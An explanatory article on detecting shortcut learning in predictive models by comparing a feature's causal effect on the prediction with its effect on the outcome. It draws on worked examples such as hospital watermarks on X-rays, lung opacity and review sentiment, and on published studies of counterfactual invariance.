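# Using causal effects to detect shortcut learning in predictive models

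## Shortcuts, interventions and the two effects an audit compares

A predictive model, or predictor, takes an input such as an X-ray, a product review or a row of patient records and predicts something not yet known, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers fit the model to past cases with known answers, and the fitting procedure keeps whatever regularities help reproduce those answers. Some of these regularities hold only in the setting the cases came from. A predictor that depends on one of them has taken a shortcut, and this is called shortcut learning.

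One way to look for shortcuts is to compare two causal effects. The first is how much the prediction changes when an auditor changes a feature of the input. The second is how much the real outcome would change if someone made the same change in the world. If the prediction changes a good deal and the outcome would not change at all, the predictor may be relying on a relationship that will not hold elsewhere. Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating the second effect, since the comparison itself is just a subtraction.

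Pneumonia screening is a well-documented case of shortcut learning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained a neural network on X-rays from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. On new X-rays from those two systems, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On X-rays from the third system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but other results in the study also suggest that the network relied on recognizing the hospital. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2%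 of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The score of 0.931 does not show this. Developers usually test a predictor on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. Because the split is random, any link between hospital and pneumonia in the training data also appears in the held-out data. A predictor can even score higher on this test by using the shortcut. When Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread over the two hospital systems, a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between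 the systems raised the score on held-out data from the same source, but not on data from Indiana.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, based their account of shortcut learning on this blind spot. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance without it, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and no test on pictures from the same distribution can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues sorted decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit only the training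 data. Others also succeed on held-out data from the same distribution, and shortcuts are the ones in this group that fail on systematically different data. The paper also grouped older terms under shortcut learning, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces.

Testing a model on data from elsewhere worked in the pneumonia case, but it does not always expose shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built like those in then-recent studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that the same shortcuts may also be present in the outside data. A poor score at a new hospital also does not show which feature is responsible. An audit by causal effects examines a specific feature named at the start.

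Researchers disagree about what a shortcut is. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three definitions in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. For an audit, the relevant definition is close to the first. A shortcut is a feature the predictor relies on even though its link with the outcome does not hold in the settings where the predictor will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the outcome beyond the core part in training but adds none in deployment. This definition does not involve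 causation. Causal effects are a way to detect shortcuts, and how well they do so is a separate question.

### Causal graphs

The vocabulary for the comparison comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. An arrow from a disease to a symptom means the disease may influence the symptom, by an amount still to be estimated. Leaving out the arrow from the symptom to the disease assumes that the symptom has no influence on the disease.

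Bellamy and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-rays. Each hospital prints its own watermark in the corner of its scans, and some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, so a certain watermark (A) is associated with the disease (Y). The watermark does not cause the disease, so the causal graph has no arrow from A to Y. If the district where a patient lives affects both the choice of hospital (hence the watermark) and the risk of infection, the graph is A ← district → Y. The district is then a confounder, a common cause that makes A and Y go together without either causing the other. An association that does not come from the feature causing the outcome is called a spurious correlation.

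Both terms are also used more loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, notes that many machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature itself (here, the watermark) a "confounder", and advises against this. The survey calls a correlation spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the task as its designers intended it. Unlike the causal sense, this definition depends on the designers' intentions.

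A mediator lies on the path by which a cause acts. Age weakens bones and weak bones break more easily, so in the graph age → bone density → fracture, bone density is a mediator. It transmits a real effect, whereas a confounder produces the appearance of one. The two can look alike in data because, as Pearl points out in his survey, a mediator also fits the usual statistical description of a confounder as a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

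Associations can also come from selection, the way cases got into the dataset. Suppose two fair coins are tossed many times, and only the tosses with at least one tails are recorded. In the record, the second coin is always tails when the first is heads, but only half the time when the first is tails. The coins don't influence each other and have no common cause, so this association comes entirely from the filter. The same thing happens in a dataset when a case's chance of inclusion depends on both the feature and the outcome. The outcome may also cause the feature, as when a disease causes a shadow on a scan. Predicting an outcome from such features is an anti-causal task.

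All of these arrangements can leave A and Y associated, but they differ in what would happen if someone changed A. Pearl's notation distinguishes association from the effect of an intervention. P(Y | A=a) is the distribution of the outcome among cases where A=a, while P(Y | do(A=a)) is its distribution if someone set A to a for everybody. In the graph, do(A=a) removes every arrow into A, fixes A at a, and leaves the other arrows unchanged. For example, many of the scans that carry the watermark of a badly hit hospital come from patients with COVID-19, but printing that watermark on every scan in the country would not change the number of infections.

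### The two effects and the gap

Let f be the predictor, X its input, and A a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0). Writing E for an average over the population, the definitions are:

- effect on the prediction = E[f(X) | do(A=1)] − E[f(X) | do(A=0)]
- effect on the outcome = E[Y | do(A=1)] − E[Y | do(A=0)]
- gap = effect on the prediction − effect on the outcome

The effect on the outcome is also called the feature's true effect. Both effects have the same form, called an average causal effect in the causal literature, and differ only in what the auditor observes after changing A. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) holds that the two effects should agree, and argues against always removing a suspect feature's influence on the prediction. If the feature has a real effect on the label, a good predictor should respond to it by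 the right amount. A predictor that responds too little to a feature with a positive effect has a negative gap.

An audit has to use the same change when it measures the effect on the prediction and the effect on the label. Overwriting the age column in a patient's record leaves the bone-density column unchanged, but a real patient who ages ten years also loses bone. An auditor who compared the effect of overwriting the column on the prediction with the effect of real ageing on the label could find a gap even in a flawless predictor. Some definitions hold everything else fixed. *Controlling Learned Effects* defines the effect on the label this way, and *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the effect on the prediction, which it calls the "model intervention effect". It is equally valid to let the change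 alter other features, provided that this is done for both the prediction and the label.

### A worked example

Let U be a hidden cause that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The feature A equals U with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The outcome Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 if U=1 and with probability 0.2 if U=0. The graph is A ← U → Y, with no arrow between A and Y. For example, U might indicate whether a patient lives in a badly hit district, A whether the watermark is present, and Y whether the patient is infected.

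A predictor that sees only A, trained on plenty of cases to output a probability, will learn the share of cases with Y=1 at each value of A. When A=1, the hidden cause is 1 with probability 0.9, so

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

When A=0, the hidden cause is 1 with probability only 0.1, so

P(Y=1 | A=0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Switch A from 0 to 1 in the input and the prediction rises from 0.26 to 0.74. The effect on the prediction is 0.48.

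Now make the same switch in the world. Setting A from outside cuts the arrow from U to A, and U goes on being a fair coin whatever value A receives:

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50,

and the sum for do(A=0) is identical. The effect on the outcome is 0, and the gap is 0.48.

| | A = 1 | A = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with Y=1 among recorded cases (what the predictor learns) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
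| Share with Y=1 when someone sets A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the predictor outputs "yes" when its estimate is above one half and "no" when it is below, it is right 74% of the time on held-out cases from the same source. No predictor using A alone could do better on those cases, so its use of A is not a statistical error. Its accuracy falls to 50% where A no longer tracks U, and to 26%, which is worse than chance, where A takes the opposite value to U nine times in ten.

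This example also shows why both effects must be on the same scale. Many classifiers report log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), instead of the probability p. On that scale, this predictor's output changes by about 2.09 when A changes, and subtracting a difference in probabilities from that figure would be meaningless. Rounding its outputs to yes (1) or no (0) makes the change 1. The predictor relies on A equally in all three versions, but only the change in probability can be compared directly with a change in how often Y occurs.

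Why subtract, when a ratio would give a figure free of units? Because the ratio here is 0.48 divided by 0, which has no value, and a true effect of zero is no odd corner case: it is what an auditor expects of a watermark. Estimates make things worse. If sampling error turns the true effect of 0 into 0.01, the ratio is 48; if the error goes the other way, to −0.01, the ratio is −48. The gap comes out at 0.47 or 0.49. (The risk ratio common in medicine, E[Y | do(A=1)] divided by E[Y | do(A=0)], is a different thing and survives perfectly well. Here it is 0.50/0.50, or 1, meaning no effect.)

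### Where each number comes from

An auditor can measure the effect on the prediction by experiment, because the predictor is a program that can run on any input. In the worked example, two queries are enough. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) consider an outside auditor who can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model.

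Intervening on a feature takes some skill when the feature is a property spread over many pixels or words. Changing one pixel of a photograph's background does nothing, as Sani and colleagues note, while a different background may change the prediction, so the auditor needs a convincing altered photograph. The auditor also cannot rely on comparing average predictions for inputs that happen to have the feature and inputs that happen to lack it. For example, a disease may cause two signs on a scan, and the network may use only one of them. The other sign will still correlate with the prediction, even though erasing it would change nothing.

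Querying a model, however many times, does not reveal an input's effect on the outcome. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model fitted to records of ice-cream sales and drownings. It will predict more drownings if someone enters higher sales, which is a true fact about the model, but selling ice cream does not cause drownings. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines business research, describes how researchers restate findings about what changes a model's prediction as findings about what changes the outcome, typically without acknowledging the difference.

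More data of the same kind would not help either. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that passive observation alone is not enough to answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data".

Reversing one arrow in the worked example shows how strict the rule is. A is now the fair coin, U copies A with probability 0.9, and Y depends on U as before, so the graph is A → U → Y. For example, A could be a drug, U a blood level that the drug raises, and Y recovery. Every combination of A, U and Y is exactly as common as before, so the two versions produce the same dataset, even if U is recorded. They also produce the same predictor, which gives Y a probability of 0.74 when A is 1 and 0.26 when A is 0. But U is now a mediator, and changing A from 0 to 1 raises the probability of Y from 0.26 to 0.74. The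 true effect is therefore 0.48, and the gap between the two effects is zero.

So even with the complete data and unlimited queries to the model, an auditor cannot tell whether the gap is 0.48 or zero. The answer depends on the direction of the arrow between A and U, which the auditor must learn from an experiment that sets A at random or from knowledge of how watermarks or drugs work. In the theory of causation, identification means showing that such knowledge, together with the available data, is enough to determine the effect.

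## When a gap between the two effects reveals a shortcut, and when it misleads

In the worked example, the watermark's gap of 0.48 correctly reveals a shortcut, because the predictor fails wherever the watermark no longer indicates the patient's district. The comparison works best on features like this, which are associated with the outcome only through a confounder.

Inferring a shortcut from a gap between the two effects requires assuming that associations due to confounding vary across settings while causal effects stay the same. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the usual argument for this assumption, that a complex causal system consists of fairly independent parts and a move to a new setting tends to change only a few of them. In language, frequencies change more readily than meanings. For example, reviewers in another setting may well dislike pizza, but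 it is hard to imagine them using "amazing" as an insult.

The assumption is reasonable but sometimes false. Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but pushing the needle by hand does not change the weather. A storm predictor that reads the barometer therefore has a large gap between the two effects, yet it will work wherever barometers work. When a direct cause of the outcome is unobserved, Cheng and colleagues accept an observed effect of that cause as a suitable substitute, which they call a "proxy". A proxy has the same graph as the watermark, A ← U → Y. Whether A is a useful proxy or a shortcut depends on how stable the effect of U on A is, which the graph does not show.

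Where the assumption holds, an intervention can also distinguish shortcut learning from an ordinary drop in performance on new data. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) studies systems that detect faked biometric input, such as synthetic speech. Almost any model does worse when the mix of inputs changes, so a lower score in a new setting does not prove that the model learned the wrong features. The paper uses the term "confounded shortcut dependency" only for reliance on a background condition that was correlated with the label in training because of a confounder. It proposes to test for this by changing that condition, leaving the real evidence of faking intact, and observing how the model responds.

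### When the outcome causes the feature

Lung opacity, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, is a sign of COVID-19 that doctors themselves look for. It is an effect of the disease, so predicting the disease from it is an anti-causal task. Suppose that half the patients in the training data are ill, and that opacity appears on the scans of 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A predictor that sees only opacity (A) will learn

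P(Y=1 | A=1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89,

P(Y=1 | A=0) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

The effect on the prediction is 0.71, but the effect on the outcome is 0, because clouding a healthy lung with smoke, for example, does not infect anyone with a virus. The gap is therefore 0.71, which is 1.5 times the gap for the watermark in the worked example, even though this predictor does not use a shortcut.

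Now suppose that a watermark appears as often as opacity does, on 80% of the scans of ill patients and 10% of the others. The gap is again 0.71. At a new hospital that prints no watermark, a predictor that relies on the watermark gives every patient a 0.18 probability of illness, so it cannot tell ill patients from the others. A predictor that relies on opacity is still right 85% of the time if half the patients there are ill. Because the two features have the same effect on the prediction, the same true effect and the same gap, more precise estimates would not help distinguish them.

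Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, use this pair of features to argue for another criterion. They look at the paths in the causal graph that connect a feature with the outcome. A path is open if it transmits association. A chain or a common cause is open unless the analyst holds the variable in the middle fixed, while a path through a common effect is closed unless the analyst holds that effect (or something it causes) fixed. Bellamy and colleagues then sort features into three types:

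- A non-shortcut feature connects with the outcome only through open paths that exist both in training and in deployment. Lung opacity is an example, because the disease clouds the lungs whichever hospital takes the X-ray.
- A shortcut feature connects with the outcome through at least one open path that does not carry over to deployment. The watermark is an example.
- An irrelevant feature has no open path to the outcome in the training data. Their example is the number of ribs.

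In their graph, the disease also affects the watermark, because infection affects which hospital admits the patient. Opacity and watermark are then both effects of COVID-19, so they can't be distinguished by the direction of the arrows, only by whether the path from the disease survives. With enough data, a learning algorithm will discard irrelevant features by itself, but it will use both of the other types. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that separating those two requires causal knowledge from experts.

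Li and colleagues cite this paper as defining a shortcut as a non-causal correlation, but that reading is too narrow. Under the classification, opacity is not a shortcut even though it does not cause COVID-19, and a shortcut can also be a cause of the outcome.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the deployment settings, so someone has to list those settings to classify a feature. If a model will only run in the four hospitals that supplied its training data, for example, the path through the watermark may persist. Bellamy and colleagues also call their scheme qualitative and informal, since they give no measure of how far a path has to persist to count as conserved. Features can also be hard to identify. Scanners from different manufacturers leave slightly different traces in an X-ray that people cannot see and that developers cannot crop out as they would a watermark.

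In anti-causal tasks, an auditor could instead change the outcome and measure how each feature responds, an option Eisenstein mentions for text that the label causes. This reversed comparison separates clouded lungs from the watermark if the patient's district determines the watermark, because infecting a patient clouds the lungs but does not move the patient to another district. If infection itself determines which hospital admits the patient, both features respond and the reversed comparison also fails.

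### When the feature is a real cause

A gap of zero can mislead too. One of the structures that Bellamy and colleagues draw for shortcuts has a feature that affects the outcome in the training setting but not in deployment. Suppose a hospital assigns patients to wards at random, and one ward has a contaminated sink. In that ward, 30% of patients pick up an infection during their stay, compared with 10% elsewhere. A predictor that uses the ward number will learn these rates, so its prediction changes by 0.20 with the ward. The true effect is also 0.20, so the gap is zero. In another hospital, where the ward with that number has a clean sink, the ward number has no effect on infection, and the predictor gives the wrong risk for everyone in that ward.

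The true effect therefore depends on the setting. An auditor who uses the effect in the second hospital finds a gap of 0.20 and gets the right answer. But auditors usually estimate the effect with data from the training setting. A zero gap there shows that the predictor has matched a causal effect, but not whether that effect will be the same in other settings.

Some features cause the outcome everywhere and still create an unstable association. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) discuss body mass index (BMI) and left ventricular hypertrophy, a heart condition detectable on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A high BMI can lead to the condition, and both alter the ECG. A model given only the ECG will learn a mixture of the two influences that suits the BMI distribution in its training data, so it will perform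 worse on a heavier or lighter population.

The obvious reaction is to make the model insensitive to BMI, and Blaas and colleagues show that this is in general the wrong one. Write V for BMI, X for the ECG and Y for the condition. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, V) = P(X | Y, V) × P(Y | V) / P(X | V).

If the new population differs only in how common each BMI is, every term on the right stays the same, because each takes V as given. A predictor that receives both X and V therefore needs no correction. P(Y | X) averages over V, so it changes with the population. In one of their simulations, 40% of the training cases had V = 1, and the signal pointed in opposite directions for the two values of V. The predictor without V did worse than guessing once more than about 80% of cases had V = 1, while the predictor with V did about as well as an ideal predictor built for the new population. They chose these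 numbers to make the effect large. In a second simulation, leaving V out made almost no difference.

The advice reverses if V and Y are associated only through a confounder, because including V can then make the predictor less robust than leaving it out. Whether to keep a column in a patient record may therefore depend on whether V causes Y. An auditor who sees a prediction respond to BMI can object only to the size of the response.

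### Direct effects and total effects

Comparing effects of different kinds is another error, already visible in the ageing example. In the earlier drug example, the drug (A) acts on recovery (Y) through a blood level (U). If the predictor sees both A and U instead of A alone, the drug adds no information beyond the blood level, so a good predictor outputs 0.8 or 0.2 depending on U and ignores A.

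An auditor who overwrites A in the input and leaves U alone will find no change in the prediction. A trial that gives the drug to patients at random will show that it raises the chance of recovery by 0.48. The predictor is flawless, but the resulting gap of −0.48 makes it look as if it has missed an important cause. The gap arises because the trial measures the total effect of A, including its effect through U, while overwriting A alone measures only the direct effect.

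| Effect of A | Blood level free to respond (total) | Blood level held fixed (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| on the prediction | 0.48 | 0 |
| on the outcome | 0.48 | 0 |
| gap | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two effects is zero within either column. If the auditor mistakenly takes the two effects from different columns, the gap is −0.48 or +0.48, depending on which effect comes from which column. A gap of +0.48 would look exactly like the one the watermark produces.

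The mistake is easy to make because the simplest way to query a model, changing one input and keeping the rest fixed, always gives a direct effect. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing an input this way moves the average prediction if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome. Their proof assumes that there are no unobserved variables, that no input is an effect of the outcome, that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph. Under these assumptions, changing a purely indirect cause has no effect on the average prediction, however strongly that cause affects the outcome. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the simplest case, M = X and Y = M. Changing X changes Y by the same amount, but X doesn't help predict Y once M is known.

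The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives an example in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Apart from random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². Raising P from 0.5 to 1 lowers the salary by 0.75 if funding is held fixed, but raises it by 1 if funding changes with P. A partial dependence plot, a standard chart of how a model's output varies with one input, shows the direct effect on the prediction. The plot would therefore slope downward for a perfect model of S, and a reader might conclude that the model penalizes people from richer families, even though children from richer families do earn more over this range.

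Loftus and colleagues also found a real mismatch that remains in a like-for-like comparison. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on data from this example. Its predictions rose with income when funding was held fixed, even though the true direct effect of income is negative.

Loftus and colleagues chart total effects on the prediction using a second causal model, which determines how the other inputs respond when one changes. This model need only cover the inputs, not the outcome, but someone has to supply it, so only the direct effect on the prediction is free of causal assumptions. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021), which trains networks to agree with prior causal knowledge, also treats direct and total effects as separate quantities, with a different procedure for each.

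An auditor who avoids mixing the two effects still has to choose between the total and direct comparisons, which can give different results. The predictor that sees only the drug passes the total comparison, because its prediction moves by 0.48 and the drug's total effect on recovery is also 0.48. It fails the direct comparison, because with the blood level fixed the drug has no effect on recovery, yet the prediction still moves by 0.48. This predictor uses the drug as a stand-in for the blood level. The failure is a false alarm if tablets are the same everywhere, but it reveals a real risk if another clinic's tablets dissolve badly, because taking the drug would then be a poor guide to the blood level.

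Duplicated inputs also make the direct comparison arbitrary. Raskutti and colleagues consider two inputs that are always equal. A model may use the first, the second or their average, and its accuracy will be the same on any data from that source. Overwriting only the first input would give an effect of 1 if the model uses the first, 0 if it uses the second, and one half if it uses the average.

### Correlation without sensitivity, and sensitivity without correlation

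Because of these difficulties, an auditor might skip interventions and look for features that correlate with the label. Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that, in language tasks, every correlation between the label and a single input feature, such as a word, is spurious. Eisenstein tests the proposal on restaurant reviews with three parts: a subject ("the pizza"), a verb phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious"). Sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

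Suppose that 40% of reviews praise pizza, 40% criticize sushi, 10% criticize pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 20% of the sushi reviews are. The subject strongly predicts whether a review is positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment. This is the familiar kind of spurious correlation, and a predictor that uses it will be less accurate in a town that prefers sushi.

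In the less familiar reverse case, each review combines "was" or "wasn't" with a good or bad adjective, and all four combinations are equally common. "Delicious" then appears in as many negative reviews ("wasn't delicious") as positive ones. No single word provides any information about the sentiment, so every feature passes the test that Gardner and colleagues proposed. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment.

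This second case also shows a problem with using an average for the gap. Changing "was" to "wasn't" turns half the reviews from positive to negative and the other half from negative to positive, so its average effect on the outcome is zero. The change also has no effect on the output of a predictor that ignores negation, so the gap is zero even though the predictor is wrong about the effect on every review. An auditor would see the fault only by computing the gap separately for reviews with positive adjectives and reviews with negative ones.

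A feature that correlates with the label isn't necessarily spurious, and a feature can matter even if it doesn't correlate with the label. Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that correlate with the label but, under a plausible causal model, don't affect it. The causal model has to come from knowledge of the task. In movie reviews, for example, the actors' identities should not determine the sentiment, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

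### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of judgement into a formal requirement. The analyst names a feature A that should not influence the prediction. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been if A had been a, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′,

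for every input except a set with probability zero. This is stricter than a zero effect on the prediction. An average effect of zero allows some predictions to rise and others to fall, whereas invariance does not allow any of them to move. The outcome does not appear in the definition. The analyst has already decided that A should not matter, and if that decision is wrong (as it would be for lung opacity), an invariant predictor is a worse one.

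Invariance is simple to check if you can produce both versions of an input, but often this is impossible. For example, it is hard to change the sentiment of an arbitrary review while preserving everything else. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for signs of invariance in ordinary data. They reason that an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that A does not influence. They use the causal graph to work out how that part relates to A and Y, and thus what an invariant predictor's outputs must look like (their Theorem 3.2).

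| Structure of the task | What holds if f is invariant to A |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the input | f(X) is independent of A among cases with the same Y |
| The input causes the outcome; A and Y may have a confounder, but there is no selection | f(X) is independent of A |
| The input causes the outcome; there may be selection but no confounder, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of A among cases with the same Y |

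"Purely spurious" here means that, given A and the part of the input that A does not influence, the rest of the input carries no further information about Y.

The hospital example shows why the direction of causation matters. Suppose opacity and watermark have the frequencies given earlier and are independent of each other among patients with the same disease status. A predictor that uses only opacity is invariant to the watermark, but its average prediction is 0.69 for scans with the watermark and 0.34 for scans without it, because a larger share of the patients with the watermark are ill. Within each disease group, the average doesn't depend on the watermark: it is 0.75 for ill patients and 0.25 for healthy ones. An auditor who expected predictions to be independent of the watermark, ignoring disease status, would wrongly reject this predictor, and a developer who enforced that independence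 would make it worse.

Veitch and colleagues saw something like this in practice. They trained a language model with penalties that pushed it towards one pattern or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in product reviews. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the anti-causal task, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive than before.

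The patterns in the table are necessary for invariance but do not guarantee it, because they describe distributions, while invariance concerns individual inputs. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, illustrate this with a binary prediction that depends on a binary A. For any given input, the prediction is always 0, always 1, a copy of A, or the opposite of A. Suppose that half of all predictions are 1, whether A is 0 or 1. This happens if half the inputs always get 0 and half always get 1, in which case the predictor is invariant. It also happens if half the predictions copy A and half reverse it, in which case changing A changes every prediction. The recorded data are identical in both cases. Fawkes and Evans prove that in general no set of independences puts any bound on how often a prediction would stay the same when A changes.

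They also prove that in models with discrete variables, except in cases with probability zero, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that A does not affect. If A affects every input, as age may come close to doing in a medical record, the only invariant predictor is a constant. These results matter a great deal for an audit when no convincing pairs of inputs exist, but less when they do, because the auditor can then run the model on a pair and test invariance directly instead of inferring it from independence.

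What does invariance buy? Veitch and colleagues give conditions under which it protects against a change of setting (their Theorem 4.2). The two settings must have the same causal graph and the same overall distribution of Y, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or in how cases are selected. One of the following must also hold:

- The outcome causes the input.
- The input causes the outcome, the association between A and Y is purely spurious, and it comes from selection without confounding.
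- The input causes the outcome, the association is purely spurious and comes from confounding without selection, and the confounder's contribution to Y simply adds to that of the part of the input that A does not influence.

Under these conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training (squared error or cross-entropy) is also the best invariant predictor in the new setting. In the review data, models trained with the matching penalty held up better when the association changed.

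The guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors. A predictor that breaks invariance may be better in every setting. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an input that equals 1 exactly when both Y and A are 1. An input of 1 proves that Y is 1 in every setting, but because A influences this input, an invariant predictor must ignore it and output a constant.

The requirement that Y keep its distribution is also strong. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that in anti-causal tasks a predictor's error depends on how common each outcome is, even if the predictor uses only stable features. If the opacity predictor is used in a clinic where 5% of patients are ill instead of 50%, opacity is as frequent among the ill and among the healthy as before, but only 30% of patients with opacity have the disease. The predictor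 still gives them a probability of 0.89. Blaas and colleagues consider a constant distribution of Y unrealistic in much of healthcare, since an older population, for instance, will have more heart disease. Recalibrating for the new rate of disease would fix the opacity predictor, but it would not fix a predictor that relies on a watermark the clinic does not print.

### Labels written by people who read the input

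Much of the trouble with anti-causal tasks would disappear if the label were an effect of the input. In many datasets it arguably is, because Y is a label that an annotator chose after looking at the image or text, rather than a measured disease or a writer's intention. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) closes with a dialogue in which one of two students argues that most supervised learning is causal for this reason. Adding an opacity to a scan before the radiologist sees it may change the label, while adding a watermark presumably will not. The true effect of the opacity on the label is then well above zero and that of the watermark is still zero, so the gap again reveals the shortcut.

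To test when this works, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) ask in *Causality matters in medical imaging* whether the annotation would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. It would if a doctor had sorted photographs of skin lesions by eye into benign, suspicious and malignant, but not if the labels came from a biopsy, because a pathology laboratory examines the tissue rather than the photograph. The same images can therefore give a causal or an anti-causal task, depending on where the labels came from. The dialogue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* acknowledges the same exception, with X-rays and tumor biopsies as its example.

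Castro and colleagues observe that a model trained on tumor outlines drawn by radiologists learns to reproduce how those radiologists draw, not the true anatomy. Likewise, a comparison based on annotators' labels can show that a model uses a feature as the annotators did. If the annotators took a shortcut themselves, for example by reading scans from a badly hit hospital with more suspicion, then the hospital's watermark has a real effect on the label. The gap between the two effects shrinks towards zero, and the comparison doesn't reveal that the model has inherited their shortcut. The label is therefore the wrong outcome for an auditor who cares about the disease.

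The presence of annotators does not settle the causal direction either. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators received a label and wrote text to fit it, so Veitch and colleagues class the task as anti-causal. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts language tasks by how their data was collected and finds that datasets for some tasks, including machine translation, mix both directions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists three opinions about handwritten digits: the writer's intended digit causes the image, the image causes the annotator's label, or hidden variables cause both the image and the label.

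Experiments with unlabeled data provide some indirect evidence on the dispute. If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs should contain no information about how labels depend on them, so extra unlabeled inputs should not help a model much. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) found that unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven datasets it classed as anti-causal and usually made little difference on the nine it classed as causal. Unlabeled images often improve image classifiers, which favors the anti-causal view of those tasks. But Castro and colleagues note that unlabeled data can also help in causal tasks by making an imperfect model more stable, so an improvement does not prove that the label causes the input.

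Asking how the labels were made is a more reliable way to find out whether the task is causal, though the answer can be mixed. Many medical datasets take their labels from radiology reports. The task would be causal if the radiologist based the report on the image. But the radiologist may also have seen a blood test, and Castro and colleagues point out that the test may have influenced the report more than anything on the scan.

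## What must be known to work out a feature's true effect

An auditor who knows how the labels were made can determine the direction of one arrow in the causal graph. To estimate a feature's true effect, the auditor also has to know what else connects the feature with the outcome, and have data on enough of those factors to isolate the feature's own contribution.

### Back-door adjustment

In the worked example, the patient's district (U) affects both the watermark (A) and infection (Y), and the watermark's true effect is 0. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records that include the district. On average they would look like this:

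| | Watermark (A = 1) | No watermark (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly hit district (U = 1) | 360 of 450 infected (80%) | 40 of 50 infected (80%) |
| Other district (U = 0) | 10 of 50 infected (20%) | 90 of 450 infected (20%) |
| Both districts | 370 of 500 infected (74%) | 130 of 500 infected (26%) |

The watermark makes no difference within either district. The bottom row shows a difference because 90% of the patients with the watermark live in the badly hit district, compared with 10% of those without it.

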